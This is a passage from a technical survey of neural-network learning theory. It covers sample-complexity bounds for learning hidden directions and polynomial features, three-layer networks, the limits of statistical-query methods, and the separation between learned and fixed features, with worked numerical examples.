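A fixed kernel needs about d² samples in every case. For β > 1/2, a fixed number of directions accounts for most of the target, so the number of samples needed does not depend on r. Ben Arous and colleagues conjecture that the middle entry can also be reduced to dr. Their online algorithm keeps the hidden weight vectors perpendicular to one another, which prevents them from all turning towards the strongest direction.

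Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, study how well a quadratic network predicts when it minimizes the training loss with weight decay. With noisy labels and suitable weight decay, the excess error is of order (n/d)^{−1+1/(2β)}. The exponent matches the one in the sample-size law of Ren and colleagues, and no estimator can improve on it.

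With too little weight decay, the network eventually fits the noise. Under the formula from Defilippis and colleagues, for β = 1 and d = 1000, the error starts to rise at about 22,000 samples, ignoring constants. It peaks near d², or a million samples, and then falls again. They obtain these rates by going outside the range where their formulas are proved, but their simulations agree closely.

A calculation in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) explains the common exponent. With noisy labels, the best possible estimator can detect a direction only if its squared weight exceeds a multiple of d/n. It therefore learns roughly (n/d)^{1/(2β)} directions, and summing the squares of the remaining weights gives the same exponent. The decay of the target's weights determines the exponent, and the training method determines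 whether the relevant amount of data is n/d or n/d^{k−1}.

### Competition between neurons

Most of these proofs either start from tiny weights or use a loss under which neurons do not interact. In both cases, a useful neuron grows by amplifying its own small overlap with a hidden direction, and the other neurons have little effect on it. Zhou and colleagues show that ordinary initialization adds competition between neurons, because the network's output is large from the start.

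They measure the mass of a group of neurons, or of the components of all neurons in some subspace, by the average squared length. Fitting the mean of the target first brings the total mass close to r. From then on, mass can grow in one place only if it shrinks in another. Let p be the mass inside the hidden subspace and q the mass outside it, suitably scaled. Up to smaller terms,

- dp/dt = p(−λ + A(1 − p − Bq) + κ(1 − p))
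- dq/dt = q(−λ + A(1 − p − Bq)).

Here λ is the strength of weight decay, A and B are positive constants that describe the control of the total mass, and κ > 0 is the advantage that the degree-2 part of the target gives to the hidden subspace. Biologists use equations of this form for species that compete for the same resources. The shared terms cancel in the ratio, so

d log(q/p)/dt = −κ(1 − p),

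and p displaces q as long as p is below 1.

The same equations describe a later stage, where p is the mass of neurons aligned with individual directions and q is the mass of neurons still spread over the subspace. In this stage, the advantage comes from the parts of degree 4 and above.

Weight decay speeds up both transfers. Without it, the advantage κ(1 − p) goes to zero as p approaches 1, and q shrinks only like 1/t. With weight decay, p settles slightly below 1, so the advantage stays positive and q shrinks exponentially.

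The theorem is still far from covering r that grows as a power of d. It requires r to lie roughly between log² d and log³ d, and because of further logarithmic factors, no r qualifies unless log d exceeds a million. It also requires a width of at least d³.

### Directions related by a symmetry

So far, the hidden directions have been unrelated, and the learner has had to find each one. In many tasks, however, the directions are copies of one another. For example, an image classifier may need the same edge detector at every position. Waber and colleagues measure how many samples a learner saves by using such a symmetry.

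Their target is

f(x) = (σ(w·x) + σ(Πw·x) + … + σ(Π^{r−1}w·x))/√r,

where Π shifts the coordinates cyclically by d/r places and w is a random unit vector. The number of directions is r = d^δ with δ below 1/2, so the shifted copies are nearly perpendicular. The link function σ is a known polynomial with information exponent k. Three learners use online SGD with a loss based on correlation:

- The **tied** network has a single trainable weight vector and applies it in all r shifted positions, as a convolutional network does.
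- The **untied** network has separate neurons and makes no use of the symmetry.
- The **augmented** learner trains the untied network, but at each step averages the loss over all r shifts of the new input, with the same label.

For k ≥ 3, the tied network and the augmented learner weakly recover a direction with about d^{k−1} samples, the same rate as when there is only one direction. The untied network needs about r d^{k−1} samples, as in the bound of Oko and colleagues for unrelated directions. With k = 3, d = 1000 and r = 32, this is about 3.2 × 10⁷ samples for the untied network and 10⁶ for the other two. Waber and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors for the step sizes they prescribe.

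Augmentation reduces the variance of the gradient by a factor of about r, because it averages over r shifts of each input. The expected loss and its gradient stay the same, since shifting an input changes neither its probability nor its label. In the drift calculation, the number of samples is proportional to the variance, and the best step size is inversely proportional to it. The augmented learner can therefore take steps r times larger and needs r times fewer of them. Each step processes r shifted inputs, however, so augmentation reduces the number of samples needed but not the number of gradient computations.

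The neuron still has to align with one of the r copies. Its initial overlaps with them behave like independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation 1/√d, and the largest is about √((2 log r)/d), or 0.08 in the example. Most of the proof shows that the overlap that starts largest stays largest, despite the noise and the influence of the other copies. It grows to a constant while the others stay close to their initial size.

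The tied network needs to find only one copy, since its shifts supply the rest. The other two learners need different neurons for different copies. Slightly more than r log r neurons, or about 110 for r = 32, cover all the copies without changing the rates.

For the quadratic link function h₂, the individual copies again cannot be identified, so the aim is to weakly recover the subspace they span. The tied and augmented learners need about d samples and the untied network needs about rd, up to logarithmic factors. The rd rate matches that of Ben Arous and colleagues for unrelated directions of equal weight. The upper bounds hold only for the pure quadratic, because higher-degree parts can change both the dynamics and what the learner can identify.

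In an experiment with h₄ and r = √d, Waber and colleagues gave each learner one weight vector, the same starting point and the same samples. They recorded the median number of samples, over ten runs, needed to reach an overlap of 0.5. The tied and augmented learners followed identical trajectories. The untied network needed more samples, and the gap widened as d grew, in line with the predicted rates of d^{3.5} for the untied network and d³ for the other two. The researchers set the step sizes by the theorem's scaling and did not tune them separately for each learner. The lower bounds apply only to these updates, so they do not rule out a better algorithm that also ignores the symmetry.

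## Features that are themselves polynomials

Each neuron of a two-layer network depends on the input through a single direction, and training can only turn that direction. Some simple targets offer no small set of directions to find. Take d = 1000 and

p(x) = (x₁² + … + x₅₀₀² − x₅₀₁² − … − x₁₀₀₀²)/√2000,

f(x) = p(x) + h₂(p(x)).

The quadratic p varies in all 1000 directions, so the hidden subspace of f is the whole input space. With r = d, the r⁴ term in the one-step theorem becomes d⁴, or 10¹² samples, which is as many as a fixed kernel needs. Learning h₂(p) requires the most samples, because squaring p produces a term xᵢ²xⱼ² for each of about 500,000 pairs of coordinates. A kernel can learn p alone from about d² samples, and given p(x), f is a quadratic in one variable. A network with a third layer can compute p first and then apply the outer function.

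### Learning the inner polynomial first

Wang, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks*, prove that a three-layer network can learn a class of targets g(p(x)) by learning p as a feature, where p has degree k and g has degree q. For inputs of dimension d, the network needs about d^k samples, while a kernel needs about d^{kq}. When k = q = 2 and d = 1000, the network needs about 10⁶ samples and the kernel about 10¹².

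The network first computes a single number,

φ(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ s(vᵢ·x + tᵢ),

and then outputs

φ(x) + Σⱼ cⱼ max(0, aⱼφ(x) + bⱼ).

The weights vᵢ, tᵢ, aⱼ and bⱼ keep their random initial values. The first stage of training fits the uᵢ while all the cⱼ are zero, and the second fits the cⱼ on fresh samples. Each stage is a kernel regression, and the kernel in the second stage depends on φ.

The activation s is a polynomial of degree k, so φ can only fit a polynomial of degree at most k. It converges to the best such approximation of the target, which takes the usual sample size of about d^k. The main lemma shows that this approximation is almost a multiple of p. Since p is a sum of many small independent terms, it is close to a Gaussian variable z. The correlation of p with g(p) is then about E[z g(z)], which equals E[g′(z)] by integration by parts. A polynomial of degree at most k that is uncorrelated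 with p is typically almost independent of p, so it has almost no correlation with g(p).

In the example, the degree-2 part of f is exactly p + (2/d) Σᵢ h₂(xᵢ). The extra term has a mean square of 4/d, or 0.004, compared with 1 for p. A kernel with 10 million samples would learn the same degree-2 part and leave the other half of the target's mean square unexplained. The three-layer network uses the degree-2 part as the input to a one-dimensional regression, and the number of samples this regression needs does not grow with d apart from logarithmic factors.

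The rate d^k leaves out how the number of samples grows as the target error shrinks. For any fixed α between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees a mean square error of about d^{−α} from d^{k+3α} samples. At d = 1000, an error of 0.1 corresponds to α = 1/3, so for k = 2 the guarantee requires 10⁹ samples rather than 10⁶, even without the logarithmic factors.

### Which polynomials qualify

The theorem has several conditions:

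- **The inner polynomial is spread out.** It is a sum of about d terms of comparable size. Each term depends on at most k directions, and the directions of different terms are perpendicular. Examples are Σᵢ ±h_k(xᵢ)/√d and a scaled sum x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆ + ….
- **It has no parts of degree below k.**
- **The average slope E[g′(z)] is not close to zero.** In other words, g has information exponent 1.
- **The inputs are Gaussian and the labels have no noise.**

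The first condition is nearly the opposite of assuming a small hidden subspace, and it excludes the standard example x₁²x₂². If p in the example had two coordinates instead of 1000, the extra piece would have a mean square of 4/2 = 2, twice that of p, and the first stage would learn a mixture of the two. The third condition excludes g = h₂, since the degree-2 part of h₂(p) is only the small extra piece. The learner also has to know k to choose the activation.

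For k = 2, every quadratic form is a sum of squares along perpendicular directions, so the first condition only requires that no direction dominate. A general quadratic has about d²/2 coefficients, so d² samples is optimal up to logarithmic factors. For k ≥ 3, most polynomials have no such decomposition, but Wang and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for any homogeneous p whose distribution is close to Gaussian.

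In their experiments, they trained all the weights together with Adam, using p(x) = Σᵢ ±h₃(xᵢ)/√d, g(z) proportional to z³, and d from 16 to 40. The test error came close to zero at roughly d³ samples, and the correlation between φ and p approached 1 at about the same point. At d = 40, d³ is 64,000, while the kernel rate d⁹ is about 2.6 × 10¹⁴.

### One step or many

An earlier and more general theorem uses a single gradient step to find the feature. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, start the middle layer at zero and keep the first layer random. After one step, the network is a function of one learned feature, which is approximately a multiple of

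(Kf)(x) = E[K(x, x′)f(x′)],

where K is the random-features kernel of the first layer. On the sphere, K multiplies the degree-ℓ part of f by a number of order d^{−ℓ} at most, so the lowest-degree part dominates Kf. If some smooth function of Kf is close to f, the network learns f from about 1/‖Kf‖² samples. Kernel regression instead has to undo the multiplication by K, and its cost depends on the highest degree in the target.

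For g(xᵀAx) with a spread-out matrix A, Kf is close to a multiple of xᵀAx and has size d^{−2}, which gives about d⁴ samples for any fixed degree of g. Many steps reduce this to d² because they fit the quadratic by regression, whereas a single step has to estimate a signal of size d^{−2} from an average with error 1/√n. At d = 1000:

| Degree of g, with quadratic p | Fixed kernel | Three layers, one step | Three layers, many steps |
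|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10¹² | 10¹² | 10⁶ |
| 3 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹² | 10⁶ |
| 4 | 10²⁴ | 10¹² | 10⁶ |

The one-step theorem also covers non-polynomial functions g with bounded slope. For g = ReLU and a suitable A, Nichani and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can match the three-layer error only if its width or its largest weight grows faster than any power of d. A two-layer network can approximate polynomials of fixed degree with polynomially many neurons, so no such bound can hold for them. For these polynomials, Nichani and colleagues only conjecture that the number of samples a two-layer network needs is a power of d whose exponent grows with the degree of g.

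### Several inner features

*Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the one-step method to targets g(p₁(x), …, p_r(x)), where the features p₁, …, p_r are spread-out quadratics. For fixed r, about d⁴ samples are enough to recover the space spanned by the features. Fitting a g of degree q then takes about r^q more samples in the best case, up to logarithmic factors. A second target built from the same features needs only the samples for fitting its own g, whereas a kernel would need d^{2q} samples for each target.

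The r quadratic features together behave like r independent Gaussian variables, so the proof reuses the one-step argument for linear hidden directions, with the quadratics in place of coordinates. As before, the average Hessian of g must have full rank. The degree-2 part of the target must also be nearly zero, for the same reason that the one-step procedure subtracts the linear part from the labels.

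With the degree-2 part removed, the first usable information is in the degree-4 part, and a single gradient step needs about d⁴ samples to extract it. The rate is therefore nearly optimal for one-step methods, but it improves on kernels only when q is at least 3. The error bound also contains the term r^{q+2}/d^{1/6}, which is about 10 when r = 2, q = 3 and d = 1000, so the guarantee is vacuous at that size.

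### Depth as repeated filtering

These two one-step methods use simple averages over the data. Let z(x) be the vector of outputs of the random first layer. Nichani and colleagues build their feature from u, the average of yz, and Fu and colleagues multiply each neuron's weights by C, the average of yzzᵀ. Dandi and colleagues, in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose that deep networks do something similar at every layer. Their procedure, Neural LoFi, repeats three operations:

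1. Compute u and C from the current representation z, starting with z = x.
2. Project z onto u and onto the eigenvectors of C with the largest absolute eigenvalues.
3. Pass the projections through random nonlinear neurons to obtain the next z.

After the last layer, a linear fit gives the prediction. The top eigenvector gives the function φ of norm 1 in the current layer's kernel space that maximizes the absolute value of the average of yφ(x)². The procedure thus favours features that are simple relative to the previous layer and whose squares correlate with the label.

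A theorem about layer-by-layer training links this procedure to gradient descent. Each layer starts with much smaller weights than the one before, and early in its training, each step approximately adds a multiple of u and a multiple of Cw to a neuron's weights w. The theorem covers a period so short that, if the weights start at size α, the Cw term changes them by at most order α². The proof therefore does not show the weights aligning with the leading eigenvectors. Dandi and colleagues hypothesize that the procedure describes deep training more generally.

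They analyse it on a target with two levels of hidden features. The first level consists of d₁ random quadratics in x, the second is one quadratic function of those, and the label is a function of the result. They predict that the first level becomes learnable at about d²d₁ samples. To support this, they prove that, for d₁ well below √d, C contains the expected signal along the true features, but they do not prove that its leading eigenvectors recover those features. Simulations support that step. With d between 80 and 140 and d₁ about √d, the test error dropped and the overlap with the true features rose near the predicted d^{2.5} samples. At d = 100 this is 100,000 samples, compared with 10⁸ for a kernel. Once a learner has the first level, the second is only a quadratic problem in d₁ variables.

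The experiments on real data use CIFAR-10 images, with the task of telling animals from vehicles:

- **Fully connected networks.** Neural LoFi had a lower test error than ridge regression and fixed random features. It matched or beat gradient descent when data were scarce or training was short, but longer training on more data overtook it. In a network trained one layer at a time, the main directions of each layer moved towards the Neural LoFi features while that layer was training. With joint training, the clean sequence disappeared.
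- **Individual features.** An eigenvector should become reliable once its correlation with the label exceeds the sampling noise. The sample sizes at which eigenvectors settled down were close to the predicted ones.
- **Convolutional networks.** Here C is an average over image positions as well as examples. The leading first-layer filters responded to colour, contrast and edges, much like those of trained networks, and deeper features responded to more specific patterns.

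The evidence is strongest for the early phase of training. The procedure uses only first- and second-order correlations, so it misses any feature that first appears at degree 3 or higher in the current representation. It also makes only one pass through the layers, so it leaves out later corrections to the early layers.

### Sawtooth functions and the cost of depth

The gaps so far grow with the input dimension. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, keep the input one-dimensional, a point on a circle, and let the depth L of the target grow. Their target is a tent-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, applied L times in a row. The result is a sawtooth with 2^{L−1} peaks, which a ReLU network with L layers of two neurons each can represent.

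On the circle, the NTK's eigenvalue at frequency k falls like 1/k², whatever the depth of the network behind the kernel. The NTK therefore needs many samples to learn high frequencies, and the sawtooth's main frequency is 2^{L−1}. Ganguli and Constantinescu put the number of samples that the NTK needs at order 4^L. They compare it with the minimax number, between about L³ and L⁴, which is how many samples the best possible method needs for the worst target among networks of the same depth, width and weight size. At L = 12, 4^L is about 17 million, or 810 times L⁴.

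The base of the exponential is probably too large, because the proof uses a worst-case bound over all functions with the sawtooth's kernel norm. A direct estimate for the sawtooth gives about 2^L, since retaining frequency k requires a ridge penalty below about 1/k², which leaves the predictor with about k effective parameters. This is still exponential in depth, but 2^L exceeds L⁴ only beyond L = 16, whereas 4^L exceeds it beyond L = 4.

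Unlike the three-layer theorems, this result includes no training guarantee. The minimax bound shows that some method could learn the sawtooth from few samples, but from about L = 5, every network that Ganguli and Constantinescu trained on it did no better than predicting the mean. The kernel has no exponential disadvantage on smooth targets, and in their tests on low-frequency cosines, it matched or beat a trained network when data were plentiful.

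The large gap in the experiments was on a different target, x₁x₂x₃x₄ with 30 inputs of ±1. With 10,000 samples, a two-layer network reached a test error of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, while the NTK did no better than predicting a constant. That target depends on only four of the 30 coordinates, so the network's advantage there comes from finding a few relevant directions, which does not require a third layer.

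## Where the guarantees stop holding

Most of the theorems so far assume a training procedure with steps that few people use in practice, inputs spread evenly over all directions, a degree and number of hidden directions that stay fixed as d grows, and a target described by a few directions or simple features. Dropping an assumption sometimes invalidates only the known proofs, but in other cases it changes the number of samples a learner needs.

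### Training with fewer special steps

In layer-wise training, the network's output can stay near zero while it learns the hidden directions, so each neuron's gradient depends only on the target. When both layers train together, the gradient also depends on what the other neurons have fitted. Redrawn biases, weights of length 1 and losses based on correlation also simplify the proofs. Two papers from 2023 drop most of these modifications, each for one simple kind of target.

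*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) studies the XOR function −x₁x₂ on d-dimensional inputs with ±1 entries. The network has ReLU neurons without biases, and both layers are trained together by minibatch SGD on the logistic loss with a constant step size. The expected loss gets close to zero with about d samples, times an unspecified power of log d, while the NTK needs about d² samples.

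The label is 1 when x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, so a neuron with a positive output weight should point along (1, −1) or (−1, 1). While the network's output is small, the neuron's component along that line grows exponentially and its component along (1, 1) shrinks. For each of the four sign patterns of x₁ and x₂, at least a tenth of the neurons become well aligned. From then on, the hidden and output weights of an aligned neuron reinforce each other, and the neuron outgrows poorly aligned ones. Training the layers together helps Glasgow's proof, because with fixed output weights the growth would be only linear and the argument would fail.

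Each batch must contain more than d fresh examples. The result covers only classification, where only the sign of the output has to be right. Without biases, ReLU neurons that all point along one axis can only produce a function with two straight pieces, which cannot equal x₁². Glasgow knows of no direct way to extend the second phase to Gaussian inputs, because the network might fit some sign patterns much better than others, and useful components could grow in the wrong direction.

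Mahankali, Haochen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent*, keep each neuron's weight vector at length 1 and give every neuron the same fixed output weight. The training is otherwise ordinary gradient descent with a small constant step size on a single dataset. The inputs lie on the sphere in d dimensions, and the target is an even polynomial of degree 4 in one unknown direction. About d^{3.1} samples and d^{4.05} neurons suffice to learn it, up to logarithmic factors, while any kernel method based on inner products needs nearly d⁴ samples.

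This network has no biases either, so it fits the link function by giving its neurons different overlaps ρ with the hidden direction. Averaging over the neurons multiplies the activation's degree-2 part by about the mean of ρ² and its degree-4 part by about the mean of ρ⁴. To match the target, these means must equal γ₂ and γ₄, the ratios of the target's degree-2 and degree-4 coefficients to the activation's. If γ₂ = 0.04, for example, a typical neuron ends with an overlap of about 0.2, far from full alignment. A solution requires γ₂² ≤ γ₄ ≤ γ₂ ≤ 1, and the theorem also assumes that γ₂ is small and γ₄ is at least 1.1γ₂². The gradient can vanish when all the neurons share the same wrong overlap, so a large part of the proof shows that the overlaps stay spread out.

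At d = 1000, d^{3.1} is 2 billion samples, about a twentieth of the kernel threshold of 4.2 × 10¹⁰. But the error bound is of order (1/log log d)², which is 0.27 at d = 1000 and still 0.03 at d = 10¹⁰⁰. Lee and colleagues later learned any polynomial of one direction from nearly d samples, but with a more heavily modified algorithm. The extra factor of about d² in the d^{3.1} bound may come from the proof. In the early phase of training, sampling errors and the useful signal both grow exponentially, so even a slightly loose bound on error growth multiplies the number of samples required by a power of d.

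### Inputs with structure

Isotropy enters most of the proofs through integration by parts. For Gaussian inputs with covariance matrix Σ, the identity becomes

E[x F(x)] = Σ E[∇F(x)].

When the inputs have covariance Σ instead of the identity, the average of yx for a single-index target points along Σu instead of u. In the one-step procedure, the leading term Hw becomes a multiple of ΣHΣw, which lies in the image of the hidden subspace under Σ but not necessarily in the subspace itself. For example, suppose u is (1, 1)/√2 in the first two coordinates, which have variances 9 and 1. The average of yx then points along (9, 1), whose overlap with u is 0.78, and more samples do not improve this overlap.

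Multiplying the inputs by Σ^{−1/2}, where Σ is their covariance, makes them isotropic, and one can estimate Σ without labels. But this also removes any advantage from higher variance along the hidden directions. That advantage can be large, as it is for kernels.

Fixing the length of the weights also has a side effect. With isotropic inputs, w·x has a variance of 1 for every weight vector w of length 1. In the example above, the variance rises from 1 to 9 as w turns from the second axis to the first, so turning a neuron also rescales its input. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir cite 2023 work by Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues showing that SGD with weights on the sphere can behave differently from standard SGD. They also cite 2025 work that extended the upper bounds for one direction to standard SGD, which took considerable extra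 work.

Real inputs are usually not Gaussian under any covariance. *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019) raised this objection early and questioned whether results for Gaussian inputs describe what networks do in practice. The framework of Shi and colleagues avoids the assumption. It allows any distribution with bounded inputs and labels, and both layers train. For a neuron with weights w and threshold b, the important quantity is

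G(w, b) = E[y x 1(w·x > b)],

which is close to the first gradient step, apart from a constant. A direction counts as a gradient feature if G points close to it, and is large enough, for at least a fraction p of random starting weights. Training then does nearly as well as the best network of a given size whose neurons all point along gradient features. When the inputs form three Gaussian clusters, for example, these features lie in three narrow cones around the cluster centres.

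To apply the theorem to a new distribution, one must still show that a good network made of gradient features exists. The required width also contains the factor 1/(pε⁴), where ε is the accuracy, which is a million for p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, before any other factors. So the framework shows how clusters can guide training, but it doesn't give a single rate in d for structured inputs.

### Factors hidden in the constants

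When a theorem treats the degree p and the number r of hidden directions as constants, a bound of order d can omit factors much larger than d. Some of these factors are unavoidable. At d = 1000, a dense polynomial of degree 4 on the hidden subspace has more than d coefficients once r reaches 10, and one of degree 8 does once r reaches 5.

Other factors depend on the method, such as κ^{2p} in the one-step theorem of Damian and colleagues. Here p is the polynomial's degree, and κ grows as the weakest direction has less effect on the target. For κ = 3, this factor is 6,561 at degree 4 and 43 million at degree 8.

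A simple classification problem shows how fast the dependence on r can grow. A halfspace is the set of inputs on one side of a hyperplane, and an intersection of k halfspaces depends on at most k directions. Under Gaussian inputs, one can find these directions from the label's correlations with polynomials of degree 1 and 2, then search the subspace they span. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Index Models*, give the running time as

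d^{O(1)} (k/ε)^{O(k²)}.

The power of d does not depend on k. If we take the second exponent to be exactly k² and set ε = 0.1, the second factor is 160,000 for two halfspaces, 2 × 10¹³ for three and 3 × 10⁴² for five.

### Parities and quadratic thresholds

If the degree grows with d, gradient methods may no longer be able to learn the target. For example, the parity of k bits is the product of k coordinates with values ±1, a polynomial of degree k with leap k. Online SGD is conjectured to need on the order of d^{k−1} samples to learn it, which is 10⁵⁷ for k = 20 and d = 1000.

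The counting argument behind the CSQ bound applies here too. Under uniform inputs, different parities are uncorrelated, so a query with tolerance τ can detect at most 1/τ² of them. With τ = 10⁻⁶, a query can detect at most 10¹² of the 3.4 × 10⁴¹ parities on 20 of 1000 coordinates, so searching through all of these parities would take more than 10²⁹ queries.

The examples contain plenty of information. If we write the bits as 0 and 1, the label is a sum modulo 2, so every noiseless example is a linear equation in 1000 unknown bits. Slightly more than 1000 random examples usually determine the solution, and Gaussian elimination finds it quickly.

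Other targets are easy to describe but have no small hidden subspace. Under Gaussian inputs with d = 1000, the squared length |x|² has mean 1000 and standard deviation 45, so about half of all inputs lie in the shell where |x|² is between 970 and 1030. Whether x lies in the shell depends only on the quadratic function |x|², but no projection onto fewer than 1000 dimensions determines it. The three-layer theorem of Wang and colleagues does not cover this target either, because the shell's indicator, as a function of |x|², rises and falls symmetrically around the mean and so has an average slope of nearly zero.

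The shell is an intersection of two quadratic thresholds, |x|² ≥ 970 and |x|² ≤ 1030. Diakonikolas and colleagues study intersections of k such conditions, where each quadratic can be arbitrary. The earlier method fits a polynomial and takes time d^{O(k²/ε²)}. Without the constant, the exponent is 400 for k = 2 and ε = 0.1. Their algorithm needs

d^{O(k)} · 2^{O(log³(1/ε))}

samples and time for fixed k, so the power of d no longer depends on the accuracy. It is not a trained network. It first finds the linear directions with a strong influence on the label, then finds the remaining quadratic features from the label's correlations with higher-degree polynomials, and finally fits a polynomial in all these features.

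They also prove that an SQ algorithm needs either queries with tolerance at most d^{−Ω(k)} or exponentially many queries. This bound holds even when all k quadratics depend on the same single direction, so the problem is not hard only because of the number of directions. On a line, k quadratic conditions can leave up to k + 1 intervals, and one can place these so that the label is uncorrelated with low-degree polynomials.

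### What the lower bounds do not cover

The query bounds are conditional limits on computation. They assume worst-case errors, whereas the noise in SGD averages to zero, comes from the examples, and changes as the weights move. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the bounds apply most cleanly to gradient descent on the whole input distribution with independent Gaussian noise added at each step.

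No statistical query (SQ) algorithm learns parities efficiently, but earlier work constructed a network on which SGD does. Such a network can carry out general learning algorithms, including Gaussian elimination, and looks nothing like the networks people use. Experiments on ordinary networks are consistent with the query bound. Barzilai and Shamir also list more natural problems, including matrix mean estimation and tensor PCA, where standard methods do better than query bounds suggest.

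To get a bound for ordinary SGD, they compare training with a random walk. With one example per step, the weights of a single neuron after T steps are

w_T = w₀ − η(a₁x₁ + … + a_T x_T),

where the number aₜ depends on the example and on everything that came before. If the aₜ were constants, the sum would point in a uniformly random direction, and its overlap with u would stay near 1/√d however long the training. Barzilai and Shamir prove that this remains roughly true for the actual aₜ as long as the expected gradient is tiny and rare, very large values of aₜ do not dominate.

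This argument gives Ben Arous and colleagues' lower bound of about d^{k−1} steps for information exponent k. It allows step sizes up to about 1/√d, which at d = 1000 is about a thousand times larger than their theorem allows for k = 3.

The same method applies to sin(u·x) when u has length √d. This function has information exponent 1, but its correlation with any single neuron not already aligned with u is about e^{−d/2}, or 10⁻²¹⁷ at d = 1000. With step sizes up to 1/d, a two-layer network of polynomial width makes essentially no progress for exp(d^{1/3}) steps, even if its activation is sine. At d = 1000 that is only 22,000 steps. The proof also works for any exponent below 1/2 in place of 1/3, and at exactly 1/2 the count would be 5 × 10¹³ steps.

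The applications of these theorems use a loss based on correlation and assume a bounded target, which rules out non-constant polynomials under Gaussian inputs. They also assume fresh examples at every step, so they do not cover training that reuses examples.

### Learned and fixed features under every input distribution

The advantage of feature learning might also depend on the input distribution, as the d^k bound for kernels does. In *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) asked whether a linear model can also learn anything that gradient descent on a reasonable network learns under every input distribution.

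The dimension complexity of a class of yes-or-no functions measures how many fixed features are needed to represent it. It is the smallest D for which a single map φ from inputs to D numbers turns every function in the class into the sign of a linear function of φ(x). For signs of polynomials of degree at most k in d variables, the monomials form such a map, with D about d^k/k!. For fixed k, the dimension complexity therefore grows at most polynomially in d, so a larger gap between fixed and learned features requires other targets.

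*A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026) gives a separation for statistical query (SQ) algorithms. The input has d = m³ bits, divided into m blocks of m² bits. Each block has an unknown conjunction, which requires certain bits to be 1 and certain others to be 0. The label is positive if at least one conjunction holds. Razborov and Sherstov's 2010 result implies that this class has dimension complexity at least 2^{cm} for some constant c > 0.

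The query algorithm works on one block at a time. If positive and negative labels are about equally common, some conjunction holds with probability at least 1/(3m). The label is positive whenever it holds, so this conjunction alone predicts the label correctly with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(5m), or 0.52 for m = 10. A recent algorithm finds a nearly best predictor of this kind on m² bits with about 2^{m^{2/3}} queries, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Boosting then combines many such weak predictors into a strong one, reducing the error to 0.01. None of these steps depends on the input distribution.

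Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class by a gradient method. Training has two stages:

1. **One step on the hidden layer.** Each hidden weight and bias moves by exactly 1 against the sign of its gradient. While computing the gradient, the algorithm adds independent random noise to each neuron's bias for each example.
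2. **SGD on the output layer**, with the hidden layer frozen.

In the first stage, the noise leaves some neurons active on only a few examples, all with positive labels. The sign step then raises the weight of every bit value that occurs in those examples. On a new input, such a neuron then computes a constant plus a small random term, minus the number of bit values in the input that appeared in none of its examples. If the block's conjunction held in all those examples, this count includes every bit value that violates the conjunction, so combinations of these neurons can approximate it. A sufficiently wide network contains enough suitable neurons by chance, whatever the input distribution.

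The total running time is at most

exp(O(m^{2/3} log²(m/ε))),

compared with a dimension complexity of at least 2^{cm}. Measured against the running time R, the dimension is at least R^{Ω((log R)^{1/3})}. This quasi-polynomial gap is larger than any power of R but much smaller than an exponential one. It also appears very late. If we set all constants to 1 and ε to 0.1, the first expression falls below the second only when m exceeds about 3 × 10⁸.

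The network has a separate group of neurons for each block, so its architecture already encodes which bits belong together. The injected noise and the sign step also make the training very different from plain SGD. Barzilai regards the question as settled for natural gradient methods, but asks whether SGD without injected noise can achieve a similar gap. Barzilai's theorem also does not cover the stricter version of the problem that Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) state in *VALG*. They ask whether a class that a fully connected ReLU network with S parameters learns in T steps of SGD always has dimension complexity at most a constant times TS.

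VALG, an AI system for research in learning theory, proved a special case in which fixed features suffice. In this case, the network has two layers and no biases, and every target h satisfies h(−x) = −h(x). The ReLU function s satisfies s(t) − s(−t) = t, so the network's outputs at x and −x differ by a linear function of x. If training reaches a small enough error under every distribution, each target must therefore be the sign of a linear function of the input. A two-layer ReLU network thus needs biases to gain anything over the raw inputs on odd targets.

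Karchmer and Malach (2025) proved in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* that if minibatch SGD learns a model without assumptions about the data distribution, then a combination of polynomially many random features can, with high probability, also approximate the target. The number of features depends on the number of gradient steps and the numerical precision. This theorem is compatible with Barzilai's lower bound because it allows approximation, whereas dimension complexity requires a single map that represents every target in the class exactly on every input. The lower bound therefore does not rule out a fixed set of random features that gives the right label on most inputs.
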